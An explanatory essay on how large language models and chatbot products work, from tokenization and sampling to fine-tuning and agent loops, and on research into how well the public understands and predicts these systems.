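# How well non-specialists can understand how current AI systems work

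## What is there to understand in a deployed AI system?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the agents that write code or browse the web on a user's behalf, run on large language models. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Its developers set the weights by training the network to predict the next piece of text over trillions of examples, and then usually train it further to follow instructions. Some public descriptions present these systems as mysteries that even their makers cannot explain, while others present them as simple pattern-matchers that anyone can grasp in a sentence. These descriptions differ partly because "how it works" can refer to the training procedure, the weights it produces, the system's behaviour or the product that a company sells. A person can know one of these well and another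 hardly at all.

### From text to a reply

A network computes with numbers, so software first cuts the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and replaces every token with an integer. The list of tokens is usually built by byte-pair encoding. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (Karpathy and Turgutlu, 2025) demonstrates the method on the string "aaabdaaabac". The algorithm finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols, "aa", and replaces it with a new symbol, Z, which gives "ZabdZabac". It then replaces "ab" with Y and "ZY" with X, which shortens the original eleven symbols to five, "XdXac". On real text, the algorithm starts from the 256 possible values of a byte and continues until the list of tokens reaches the size the developers want. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had 50,257 tokens. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives 201,088 for two newer models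 whose weights anyone can download.

The way text is cut into tokens can look arbitrary. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Tokenization" into two tokens and the number 677 into two, but keeps 127 as one. Karpathy and Turgutlu trace much of the odd behaviour of language models to tokenization, including trouble with spelling. The link to spelling makes sense because the model receives a single integer for a group of letters, and nothing in the integer shows which letters they are.

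Inside the network, each integer selects a vector, a list of numbers set by training, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and a feed-forward step then transforms each position on its own. Karpathy's *microgpt*, a February 2026 guide to a toy model that generates first names letter by letter, illustrates attention with the second "m" in "emma", where it could pick out the earlier "e" and carry forward the fact that a vowel came recently. After the last layer, the network produces one score for every token in the vocabulary. The largest model in the K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family that the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released with its data and code, has 61 layers and a vocabulary of 250,624, so it computes about a quarter of a million scores for each token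 it writes.

A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If token $i$ has score $s_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is a setting called temperature. Take just three candidates with scores 2, 1 and 0, and let $T = 1$. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, they add up to 11.11, and dividing each by the sum gives roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At $T = 0.5$ the scores double to 4, 2 and 0 before the exponential, and the favourite pulls further ahead.

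| Candidate | Score | Probability at T = 0.5 | at T = 1 | at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| B | 1 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| C | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

Software then draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. It repeats this until it draws a token that marks the end. A reply of 300 tokens takes about 300 rounds, depending on the methods engineers use to speed up the process. If the software draws an unlikely token early, the network uses that token in computing the probabilities for every later one. At ordinary temperature settings the same prompt can give different replies, but as the temperature approaches zero the software always picks the most likely token and, in principle, always gives the same reply.

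Nothing in this loop checks whether the sentence is true. Karpathy describes both the toy model's invented name "karia" and a chatbot's confident false statement as plausible continuations that happen not to be real. A product can add a search or a check, but that requires extra components or extra text.

### Where the scores come from

Karpathy's script for the toy model contains the whole training procedure in 200 lines of Python. Its data are 32,000 names, and the model's 4,192 weights start out as random numbers. At each step, the script takes one name and, at every position, compares the model's probabilities with the actual next letter. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right letter. If B is right in the table above, the loss at $T = 1$ is about 1.4; if the model had given B a probability of 0.9, the loss would be about 0.1. The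 script uses calculus to find the direction in which a small nudge to each weight lowers the loss, then nudges all 4,192 weights. Over a thousand steps, the loss falls from about 3.3, the level of blind guessing among 27 symbols, to about 2.37. This means the typical probability on the right letter rises from 1 in 27 to about 1 in 11, which is enough for the model to produce names like "kamon" and "vialan".

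Pretraining is this procedure at scale. *K2-Horizon* reports that its flagship model, which has 375 billion weights, was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens covering web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and many languages. The team's own pipelines generated about 10 trillion tokens of the model family's pretraining data, so such a model is only partly "trained on the internet". The resulting model completes documents. If it is given a question, it may well continue with more questions, because many documents do.

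Fine-tuning turns a model that completes text into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue the same training with curated conversations instead of documents. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, which people, another model or a program score, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. For the flagship K2 model, the team trained five separate copies this way, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and instruction following that includes abstaining when appropriate. Each copy acted in an environment such as a sandbox or a search engine, and a verifier scored the outcome. The team then merged the five sets of weights into one model and trained it on another round of demonstrations. Lin (2026) stresses in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that fine-tuning changes the same weights that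 hold a model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a removable filter over an unchanged core.

People often say that a language model "only predicts the next word". This is true of its output, since even a fine-tuned model produces probabilities for one token at a time. But it no longer describes what the developers optimised once they train the model with a verifier that rewards programs that run rather than programs that merely look likely.

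Reinforcement learning also shaped the models that write a long intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) credits OpenAI's o1, of December 2024, with showing that longer, trained reasoning traces could improve performance in mathematics and coding. The model generates a chain of thought as it does any other text, token by token, and the answer that follows depends on those tokens. The gpt-oss format, as *LLMs4All* (2025) describes it, puts chain of thought, tool calls and final output in separate channels, so a product can show the user only the final output. A chain of thought reads like a report of how the model reached its answer, but it may not be one, because rewarding the right outcome favours text that leads to that outcome, whether or not the text describes the computation.

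### The product around the model

A user's message is often a small part of what the model receives. The product's software adds it to one long text that also contains the developer's instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, and sometimes notes from earlier sessions or documents found by a search. The model continues this text, which grows with each turn, though the user sees an exchange between two parties. Filters may check the text before it reaches the model or the reply before it reaches the user.

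An agent also needs a loop. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (2026) describes a minimal one for coding tasks. A program turns the conversation into tokens, queries the model and parses the reply. If the reply contains a tool call, the program reads the tool's name and arguments, runs the tool in a sealed-off container, appends the result to the conversation and repeats the process with the longer text. Otherwise, it stops. The model only produces text, while ordinary software carries out actions such as deleting a file or sending a request, with whatever permissions somebody gave it.

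### Four distinctions

Lin, a psychologist at Yonsei University, condenses this into a minimal working model based on four distinctions and uses them to diagnose six common misconceptions about LLMs.

A deployed system's performance depends on more than the objective its model was trained on. Lin cites GeneGPT, a system that connected an OpenAI model to genomics databases and scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark where LLMs without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The comparison involves different models, so tools may not account for the entire gap. The same article includes a cleaner comparison, which used the same GPT-4 weights with and without search. GPT-4's accuracy on a test of up-to-date factual questions improved by 32.6 to 49.0% when a search supplied it with documents. Message format also affects performance. *In harmony with gpt-oss* identifies it as a major factor in the gap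 between OpenAI's published scores for gpt-oss-20b and those others could reproduce, because OpenAI had trained the model on one format and existing software converted everything to another.

A single sample also differs from the learned distribution. At temperature 1, candidate C in the table turns up about once in eleven draws; at 0.5, about once in sixty-three. A person who tries a prompt once and posts the screenshot has seen one draw, under settings the company chose. Lin likewise attributes much of the cautious "assistant voice" of chatbots to low temperatures and long system prompts.

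Memory needs a threefold split. Some information is in the weights, as a lossy compression of the training data, and ordinary use leaves it unchanged. Some is in the context, the text currently in front of the model, and drops out of reach when it no longer fits. The rest sits in outside storage: logs, user profiles, document collections. Suppose a user mentions a nut allergy in March and the chatbot brings it up in June. The weights did not learn about the allergy. The product saved a note and pasted it into the prompt. (The company may also keep the March conversation and use it to train a later model, which is a separate route with separate privacy consequences.)

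Lin's last distinction, between competence at tasks and agency, differs from the other three, which an engineer with access to the product could settle by inspection. Lin proposes describing what a system can reliably do in functional terms and reserving words like "belief" and "intention" for carefully specified roles in its operation. Lin also asserts that current systems lack human-like understanding, unified intentions and consciousness, but one can accept the distinction without this philosophical position. The distinction is especially useful for agents because a tool loop can, as Lin acknowledges, steer towards a goal over many steps, while each call to the model remains a prediction of the next token.

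### Recipe, mechanism, behaviour, product

The training recipe is the easiest of these to understand, and a motivated outsider can learn much of it. Karpathy took the same approach at a larger scale with nanochat, which Willison (2025) describes in *nanochat* as a full ChatGPT-style system, including a web interface, in around 8,000 lines of code. Training it for four hours on eight rented processors costs about $100 and produces a model that can hold a rudimentary conversation. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million processor-hours, compared with nanochat's 32. Karpathy thinks the differences between the toy and a commercial model are important and expensive engineering that doesn't change the core algorithm.

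Karpathy goes further when he discusses whether such a model understands anything: "the mechanism is fully contained in the 200 lines above." That is true of the recipe for building and running the model, but misleading about the trained model itself. Karpathy lists the tendency of "q" and "u" to appear together among the regularities that a model learns from training on names. That rule isn't written in the script but is somewhere in the 4,192 numbers the script produced. Those numbers, with the computation they carry out, are the learned mechanism. In a model this small, someone could perhaps find the rule in an afternoon, but commercial models have hundreds of billions of weights, and *From BERT to Frontier Agents* puts Kimi K3, an open-weight model of July 2026, at 2.8 trillion.

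Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, made the same distinction before today's chatbots existed. Researchers understand the code that builds an image classifier or a Go program and teach it to students, and they can inspect every weight and intermediate value of the trained network. But Lillicrap and Kording wrote that nobody they knew could say how the network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the weights.

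Their explanation is compressibility. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough for unbeatable play. Nobody has found such a list for Go. Networks that recognise everyday objects are hard to compress below about 100,000 numbers, and even the compressed versions are unreadable. On this account, that is because such a network has to store many facts about a complicated world, and most of them (that balloons are rubber or foil, that clowns and children hold them) do not follow from any shorter rule.

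The argument gives strong reason to doubt that a short description could perform as well as the network. It gives less reason to doubt that a short account could correctly explain how a network handles one kind of input, and researchers have since found some accounts like this for language models. Lillicrap and Kording also left open the possibility that compact descriptions might be found.

Behaviour is a separate object of study, open to anyone with an account and some patience. The product as people use it is another, and knowing only about the model can mislead people about how well its users will perform. Lin describes a 2024 randomised trial of diagnostic reasoning in which GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than physicians using conventional resources. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 points higher than that same group, a difference that was not statistically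 significant. A follow-up used the same cases but had the clinician and the AI assess each one independently before the AI wrote a synthesis. Clinicians using this workflow scored 82 to 85%, against 75% with conventional resources.

"Understanding AI" can mean at least three things, and a person can do one without the others. One is to describe the recipe. Another is to predict what a system will do, which a heavy user may manage without ever having heard of a token. Knowing the recipe helps a little with prediction. For example, someone who knows that weights stay fixed in use will expect a chatbot to forget anything a product feature hasn't saved. But nobody could work out from microgpt's 200 lines which medical questions a commercial model gets wrong.

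The hardest is to explain why one particular output occurred. Suppose the draw in the table produced C, even though A had a probability of 0.67. Chance is the only explanation for why the draw produced C rather than A. Explaining why C had a probability of 0.09, and not one in a million, requires understanding the learned mechanism. In a real product, one must also work out which component was responsible. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, refuses certain political questions in its official app, and anyone who has tried a few can predict the next refusal. According to Lin, the censorship comes partly from the weights and partly from filters on the company's servers. The public weights make it easier to separate the two, because outsiders can run the model without the app. With a closed model, outsiders have no good way to tell whether a refusal comes from the weights or from a filter.

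### Which kinds of opacity can education remove?

People may be unable to understand how a system works for different reasons. Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016), an article about spam filters, credit scoring and other automated classification, distinguishes three sources of this opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, the observer's lack of technical training, and the nature of machine-learning algorithms combined with the scale at which they run. The article predates today's chatbots, but its categories also apply to them fairly well.

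Education removes only one of the obstacles to understanding, the lack of training. The working model set out here requires fairly little training. Readers need to understand exponentials and random draws, and get used to the word "token". Reading the actual code takes more training.

Teaching people about AI cannot make up for what developers don't disclose. A professor of computer science has no more access to a closed product's system prompt, filters or training data than a schoolchild does. Open weights help only partly, because developers rarely release the data, intermediate states and decisions behind even open-weight models, as *K2-Horizon* notes. The K2 Team's own release includes 380 states of six models saved at successive points in training, 21.6 terabytes of training data and 17 code repositories, which leaves very little about those models secret. The release changes almost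 nothing directly for a reader without technical training, but it lets others check claims on that reader's behalf.

Full disclosure and a perfect education would not remove the opacity that comes from machine learning itself. It affects developers too, and only research into the learned mechanism can reduce it. A course can usefully teach people that this opacity exists and where it lies, because the claim that "even the makers don't understand it" is true of much of what happens in the weights but wrong about the rest of the product. The makers chose the training data, wrote the instructions, built the filters and decided which tools an agent may call. When outsiders don't know what those are, it is usually because nobody has told them.

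## How much do non-specialists know about how chatbots work?

People need little technical background to understand how a chatbot is trained and the loop it uses to write a reply, but few seem to have learned about either. The most direct evidence is a poll of 2,301 American adults that the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and Tavern Research ran in August 2025. They weighted the sample to match the national population, reported a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points and published the full dataset. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) analyses that dataset further.

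Most people (86%) knew that chatbots write and answer questions with text, but only 39% knew that AI systems learn to write by reading huge amounts of text. 33% thought programmers had written down rules for writing, and 23% thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions.

The pollsters also asked what a tool like ChatGPT does when it gets a question. Only 28% chose the right answer, that it predicts which words should come next, based on patterns it has learned. The most common choice, at 45%, was that it looks up the exact answer in a database. Another 21% chose a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a human in the background writes each reply.

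Regular users did no better, with 27% answering correctly and 44% choosing the database. Users were also no more likely than non-users to know that "hallucination" means a chatbot making things up (49% against 52%). Among all respondents, 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind. Frequent users did do better on the question about how AI learns to write, as did college graduates. Experience may therefore teach people something, but it doesn't seem to teach them what happens when they send a chatbot a prompt.

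Mishra worries that people who think chatbots use a database will trust the answers too much. This is plausible, but Mishra gives no figures linking the belief to trust.

Many more people now have a practical reason to understand how chatbots work. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that 49% use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, according to Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical*. ChatGPT is the most widely used, at 44% of adults, followed by Gemini at 24%. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the most common use is searching for information, which 42% of chatbot users mentioned, while 20% mentioned medical advice. If people mostly use chatbots in place of search engines, that may help explain why they think the two work the same way.

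Non-specialists don't read much that would correct their misunderstandings. Pew Research Center (2025) analysed respondents' browsing data and found that only 8% visited a news article that discussed AI in depth. Respondents mostly saw AI described in generic terms, brand names and marketing language, such as products "powered" by AI. The data don't cover what people learn from television, colleagues or school.

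### What a multiple-choice answer can show

In the poll, 28% of respondents answered correctly, close to the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. But they can't all have been guessing at random, because then about 25% would have chosen the human writer, and only 6% did.

If everyone who didn't know the answer picked one of the four at random, each answer would have drawn the same number of guessers. Only 6% chose the human writer, so at most 24% of the sample were guessing, and at least 22% had some reason to choose the right answer. But people who guess usually rule out the silliest option first. If the guessers all dismissed the human writer and split evenly among the other three answers, no more than 21% could have guessed each one, because only 21% chose the script. Up to 63% of the sample could then have been guessing, and as few as 7% would have had a reason to choose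 the right answer.

| Answer | Chose it | Minimum with a reason, if guessers use all four options | Minimum with a reason, if guessers rule out the human writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks it up in a database | 45% | 39% | 24% |
| Guesses the next words | 28% | 22% | 7% |
| Follows a prewritten script | 21% | 15% | 0% |
| A human writes it | 6% | 0% | 6% |

Both models are crude, and people who guess probably lean towards whatever sounds familiar. Still, the evidence that people believe in a database holds up fairly well under both, while the share who know the right answer could be almost anything up to 28%.

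The database answer poses a different problem because it is partly true of some products. Many chatbots now search the web and add the documents they find to the model's context, so someone who has watched a chatbot list its sources has good grounds for saying that it looks things up. They would still be wrong to say that it looks up an "exact answer", because the model writes the reply token by token even when it has the documents, and can misreport them. A pollster could separate the two beliefs by asking whether the wording of a reply existed anywhere before the user typed the question.

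Conversely, a person can pick the right answer, "It predicts the next word", because they recognise a stock phrase, without being able to apply it. Follow-up questions would help here too, such as whether the same question can get two different answers, or whether the model learns from a conversation while it is going on. Someone with even a rough understanding of how chatbots work could answer both, while someone who only remembered the phrase would have to guess.

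A longer test can reveal combinations of mistaken beliefs, where a single-question poll would record only one. In *GenAI-101*, Rismanchian, Babar and Doroudi (2025) gave 14 multiple-choice questions to 568 US undergraduates in March and May 2024, and wrote the wrong options to match known misconceptions. They then grouped the students by their pattern of answers. One group, 28% of the sample, mistakenly said both that language models search a database to find the best code for a problem and that they get multiplication wrong because, like humans, they work through it step by step and make mistakes. The sample is not typical of the public, which might well do worse, since 44% of the students were studying computer science.

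Part of the test's answer key also went out of date quickly. In early 2024, "step by step, like a human" was a poor description of how a chatbot multiplies, and choosing it marked a student as confused. That option is now partly right, because a model that writes a chain of thought before it answers may work through a multiplication in steps and make a mistake in one of them.

Rismanchian and colleagues also asked the students how likely a chatbot was to succeed at 17 tasks, and compared their ratings with how ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini actually performed. About 84% thought it "very likely" that a chatbot could list five words with two a's each, which those models usually failed to do, though the same rating might be sensible for a 2026 model. Each extra unit on the researchers' knowledge scale went with a fall of about 6 percentage points in the share of tasks on which students overestimated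 chatbots. Frequent users knew slightly more than others, but they overestimated chatbots slightly more than less frequent users with the same knowledge. These are correlations, and the differences between frequent and other users are small, but they fit the Searchlight finding that using a chatbot is a poor way to learn how it works.

### What people say in their own words

Interviews avoid prompting people with ready-made answers. They typically involve only a few dozen people, so they can show which folk theories exist but not how common each one is.

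In interviews, some people also say that image generators retrieve existing pictures. *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation* (2026) reports that five participants believed an image generator searches for online images and combines them, and five others believed it retrieves results from an existing dataset. Image generators differ from language models, but they don't retrieve stored content either. These beliefs influenced what the participants did when a result disappointed them. Several blamed their own wording and tried another prompt, and one said that the AI "has tried its best to answer my instructions." Trying another prompt is reasonable if the right picture already exists and the only problem is a bad query, but less so if the model can't draw what the user asked for.

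Memory causes more confusion, partly because the products have changed. In the interviews in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), some participants thought that a chatbot's memory lasts only as long as the chat window. Others saw memory as an extension of the training data, confusing the model's weights with the notes that a product stores about a user. Others thought it actively processes information, and many said they didn't know.

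The first of these beliefs was once correct. Early chatbots kept nothing from one session to the next, but ChatGPT's Memory feature now extracts facts about a user and keeps them across chats. People who learned how chatbots worked before such features existed, and had no reason to check again, now hold an outdated belief that affects their privacy. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) cites earlier research finding that most users assume sensitive things they tell a chatbot stay within that chat. The belief also leads to the common trick of opening a new chat when the old one is stuck on a bad instruction. This clears the conversation from the context, but not notes saved to memory.

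Other researchers have looked for misconceptions in what people type. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) uses conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Human annotators checked 754 conversations about programming and found at least one possible misconception in 450 of them. This 60% rate can't be generalized to all programmers' conversations, because a language model had already selected the ones that seemed likely to contain misconceptions. The annotators also had to infer what users believed from the wording of their prompts, and a user who asks for something the chatbot can't do may just be testing whether it can.

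People are also unsure which companies receive the data they give a chatbot. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, had 21 people go through booking a New York hotel with two chatbots and then draw where their data went. Google's Gemini used Google's own hotel search, while ChatGPT used a plugin from Expedia, a separate company. Participants nevertheless drew simpler and more uniform pictures of the ChatGPT arrangement, trusted it more and had fewer concerns about it. The interviews can't establish that the simpler picture caused the trust, but it is worrying that participants were more comfortable with the arrangement they drew in less detail.

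Other folk theories concern what the chatbot wants. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative chatbot behaviour, some participants speculated about the technical design behind flattering or authoritative replies, while others took the replies as the system's own attempts to persuade them. The difference affects whether a user blames the model, the company or themselves. Experience also seems to affect how people interpret replies. According to *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), a study by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro found that people with a computer-science background or heavy experience of language models treated nonsensical replies as errors and carried on, while novices saw them as something the model had done of its own accord and found them uncanny. Heavy use may therefore teach people to expect faults, even if they still believe the chatbot draws its answers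 from a database.

### Why people think they know

People have to notice a misunderstanding before they can correct it, and psychologists have studied for decades why this is hard. In 2002 Rozenblit and Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency to overrate how well one can explain how something works until one has to do it. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener, and then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of them. They then answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again, and their ratings fell. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts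 (such as capital cities), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta).

This may be partly because people mistake knowing how to use a device for knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a Bluetooth speaker. They want to know which button to press, and an answer about radio waves would not help. This confusion is more likely with chatbots than with most devices, since the user only has to type a sentence. When a survey asks people to rate their understanding of "how ChatGPT works", they may well be rating how comfortably they use it.

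Elsayed and Verheyen (2024) tested the illusion on ChatGPT in *ChatGPT and the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*. In April and May 2023 they recruited 170 high-school and university students, excluding computer scientists. Most of the students were of Arab descent. They first rated their understanding of ChatGPT at 4.17 out of 7 on average. Then 80 of them wrote out, step by step, how ChatGPT produces a response, and their ratings fell significantly. About 36% of the explanations described only what ChatGPT is for or how to use it, not how it works, as in "I ask it questions and it answers me".

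The other 90 students read a university's warning against submitting AI-written text. The warning didn't explain how ChatGPT works, but the students rated their own understanding higher after reading it. Elsayed and Verheyen suggest that the students may have felt they were supposed to understand more, or may have had only a vague idea of what "understanding" meant. Either way, people can rate their understanding higher without having learned more.

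The fall in the first group also has more than one possible explanation. The students may have discovered specific gaps in their knowledge of ChatGPT, or trying to explain anything may make people more modest in general. The second explanation is plausible because Meyers, Budge and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion. The effect has appeared in at least one other setting. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) had non-technical participants play lenders who saw an AI system's risk predictions for 16 loan requests, and most rated their understanding of the system lower after trying to explain its behaviour.

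People's ratings of their own understanding can also fail to rise when they learn something. In *Better Together?* (2024), a majority of AI novices gave their understanding the same score before and after they saw explanations of an AI system, while saying aloud that they now understood it better. They had learned from the explanations how much more there was to know, and had raised their standard for good understanding. Judged by such ratings, a course that taught people a lot about chatbots could look useless or even harmful.

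People can also underrate what they know. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) summarizes a 2020 survey of Australians, conducted before today's chatbots, which found that most had a sufficient working understanding of AI even if they said they lacked knowledge. Some of the difference between overrating and underrating may come from the wording of the question, because "AI" sounds like a technical subject that people should have studied, while ChatGPT is an everyday app.

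### Do practitioners see something different?

Loakman and Lin, computer scientists at Sheffield and Manchester, compared answers collected in 2025 from 76 people who research or build AI and 212 members of the public. The public was less willing to attribute a mind to AI. On a scale from 1 (a strong no) to 5 (a strong yes), the public averaged 1.44 when asked whether AI is capable of "thinking and being conscious", and the practitioners averaged 2.22. The gap was wider on whether AI can be creative, with averages of 1.50 and 2.53. About 74% of the public strongly rejected the idea that AI can be creative, compared with 32% of practitioners.

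The practitioners' answers are not necessarily the correct ones, because two people could agree on every technical fact about a language model and still answer these questions differently. The question about thinking and consciousness combines two things, and many people would give a different answer for each. The answer on creativity depends on the definition. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners may count any new combination of learned material as creative, while other people expect an intention behind it.

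The sample also has problems. Loakman and Lin recruited through university mailing lists, social media and a survey-exchange site, and 30% of the group they called the public worked in technology. About 77% of that group took a negative view of AI's long-term effect on society, while 40% of respondents in Pew's nationally representative survey said that AI would be worse for society. The questions were worded differently, but the gap is large enough to suggest that Loakman and Lin's respondents were unusually hostile to AI, and they may have rejected machine creativity partly for that reason.

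Loakman and Lin used self-ratings to decide who counted as a practitioner, removing researchers and developers who rated their own general or technical knowledge of AI below 3 out of 5. This is a sensible way to catch people who ticked the wrong box, but it can't establish how much the rest knew. The *GenAI-101* test gives better evidence of how much training helps. Computer-science students on an introductory AI course scored significantly higher than everyone else, including computer-science students elsewhere, although the course didn't cover large language models. After Rismanchian and colleagues accounted for that group and for other differences between the students, computer-science majors had no clear advantage over students outside science and engineering.

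## Can people predict an AI system's behaviour without knowing its mechanism?

A mental model, the picture of a system that someone uses to predict what it will do, can work well in familiar situations and fail elsewhere. For example, a person who thinks ChatGPT looks up its answers in a database is wrong about the mechanism, but will still correctly expect it to name the capital of France. The same belief misleads them when they ask for five references on an obscure subject and get two that don't exist.

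Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) point out in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* that people can use a refrigerator's controls without understanding the refrigeration cycle. Someone who thinks a refrigerator makes cold, when it actually pumps heat out of the box and into the kitchen, can still correctly predict that turning the dial will make the milk colder if the door is shut. Their prediction would be wrong only if they left the door open to cool the kitchen, because this would make the kitchen warmer.

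### Predicting how an algorithm ranks posts

Popowski and colleagues propose that people can predict an algorithm's behaviour if and only if it meets three conditions, however complex its computation is. The idea behind the algorithm must be familiar enough to come to mind ("available"). The person must be able to think of that idea as one unit rather than a bundle of unrelated factors ("compact"). Finally, the algorithm must apply the idea as the person would ("aligned", which doesn't refer to human values here).

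A preregistered experiment tested whether people could predict how an algorithm would rank social media posts without being told its rule. It involved 1,250 people in the United States, about 50 for each of 25 algorithms. Each participant spent at least a minute studying a feed of real political posts, with their likes, views and dates. The algorithm had ranked half of these posts very high and half very low. Participants then answered ten practice questions with feedback and 30 test questions without it. Each question showed two posts and asked which one the algorithm would rank higher, so guessing would be right about half the time.

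Participants predicted correctly 85% of the time when the algorithm met all three conditions and 54% of the time when it failed at least one. They predicted even the hardest of the five algorithms that met every condition more accurately (79.6%) than the easiest of the other twenty (61.6%).

| Ranking rule | How the computer applied it | Condition it failed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likes | Count | None | About 80% or more |
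| How factual the post sounds | GPT-4o rating | None | About 80% or more |
| Writing quality | GPT-4o rating | None | About 80% or more |
| Most first-person pronouns | Count | Familiar idea | 60% or less |
| Share of odd digits in the likes, views and so on | Count | Familiar idea | 60% or less |
| Mentions of time | GPT-4o rating | Familiar idea | Just over 60% |
| Likes minus 20 × retweets, divided by views | Formula | Single unit | 60% or less |
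| Caring tone | Small language model, often inaccurate | Applied as a person would | 60% or less |

People predicted GPT-4o's ratings of writing quality far better than they predicted the pronoun count, even though counting pronouns takes a few lines of code and nobody can write down the mechanism that GPT-4o, a large language model, has learned.

The participants' main difficulty was finding the rule. Those whose description fully matched the real rule predicted correctly 97.5% of the time, whichever algorithm they had. When the algorithm met all three conditions, 61% of participants gave a description that matched strongly or fully, compared with less than 1% otherwise. People who couldn't predict the pronoun count would presumably have done very well if someone had told them, "It counts words like *I* and *we*." That sentence describes what the algorithm does without explaining how the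 computer does it.

Some participants did well with the wrong rule. One thought that the algorithm put shorter posts first and was right 87% of the time, although it used the formula with likes, retweets and views. In the writing-quality feed, someone who believed that the algorithm favoured polite posts could have been right about 85% of the time, because the two rankings agreed on that share of pairs. In an earlier version of the study, people also predicted a ranking by likes divided by views better than the theory predicted for a rule that combines two factors. Popowski and colleagues traced this to correlated rules, and showed in a follow-up that accuracy fell when they chose posts without the correlations. They left that algorithm out of the final experiment, partly because two factors are a borderline case. They also decided themselves which algorithms met which conditions. The experiment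 therefore supports the theory well for clear-cut cases, but provides less evidence about the many systems in between.

Feed ranking is also easy to predict. Each test pair set a post from the top eighth of the ranking against one from the bottom eighth, and the rule never changed. An agent that books travel or edits code has thousands of possible next actions, and each one changes the situation for the next. A person who could predict each step with 85% accuracy would get ten in a row right only about 20% of the time, if the steps were independent. They may not need to if they only care whether the hotel gets booked. But they can't predict from the familiar idea "it books a hotel" what the agent will do when the payment fails, or whether it will use a permission they had forgotten they gave it. Popowski and colleagues themselves warn that predicting errors often requires knowledge of the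 internals.

### From one answer to the next

Users of a chatbot have to decide which tasks to give it, usually after seeing it do a few others. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) use an example of two models to show how this can go wrong. Both models answer every arithmetic question correctly. The narrow model can do nothing else, while the broad one can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Users of the narrow model soon learn to give it only arithmetic, so they get no wrong answers. Users of the broad model may conclude that it can do all mathematics and get wrong answers when they give it single-variable problems. They can therefore get worse results even though the broad model is at least as good on every question.

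Vafa and colleagues measured how people generalise from a language model's answers. They asked survey participants how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and then asked again. They collected 18,972 such examples, with questions from 79 tasks in standard tests, including chemistry, law and logic puzzles.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one didn't change people's expectations about the other. Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's expectations. It reached an AUC of 0.81, meaning that it scored a random pair where expectations changed above a random pair where they didn't 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. According to BERT's predictions, people are more likely to change their expectations after a wrong answer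 (46%) than after a right one (32%).

Vafa and colleagues then used BERT as a stand-in for the participants, and compared its estimates of their beliefs with the actual performance of eight models from 2023 or earlier. For one question, the score is

$$\ell_\alpha(y,b) = yb + \alpha(1-y)(1-b)$$

where $y$ is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and $b$ is the person's estimate of the probability that it will. The score is high when people trust answers that turn out right and doubt answers that turn out wrong, and $\alpha$ sets how much the wrong ones count. At $\alpha = 1$ it suits someone who would use the model whenever they thought it more likely right than wrong. At $\alpha = 99$ it suits someone who would want to be 99% sure. The table gives average scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, for three of the eight models.

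| Model | 50% sure | 90% sure | 95% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, scored best at the 50% threshold and worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. This is plausible, since people have more reason to trust a model on the next question if it gets the first one right more often.

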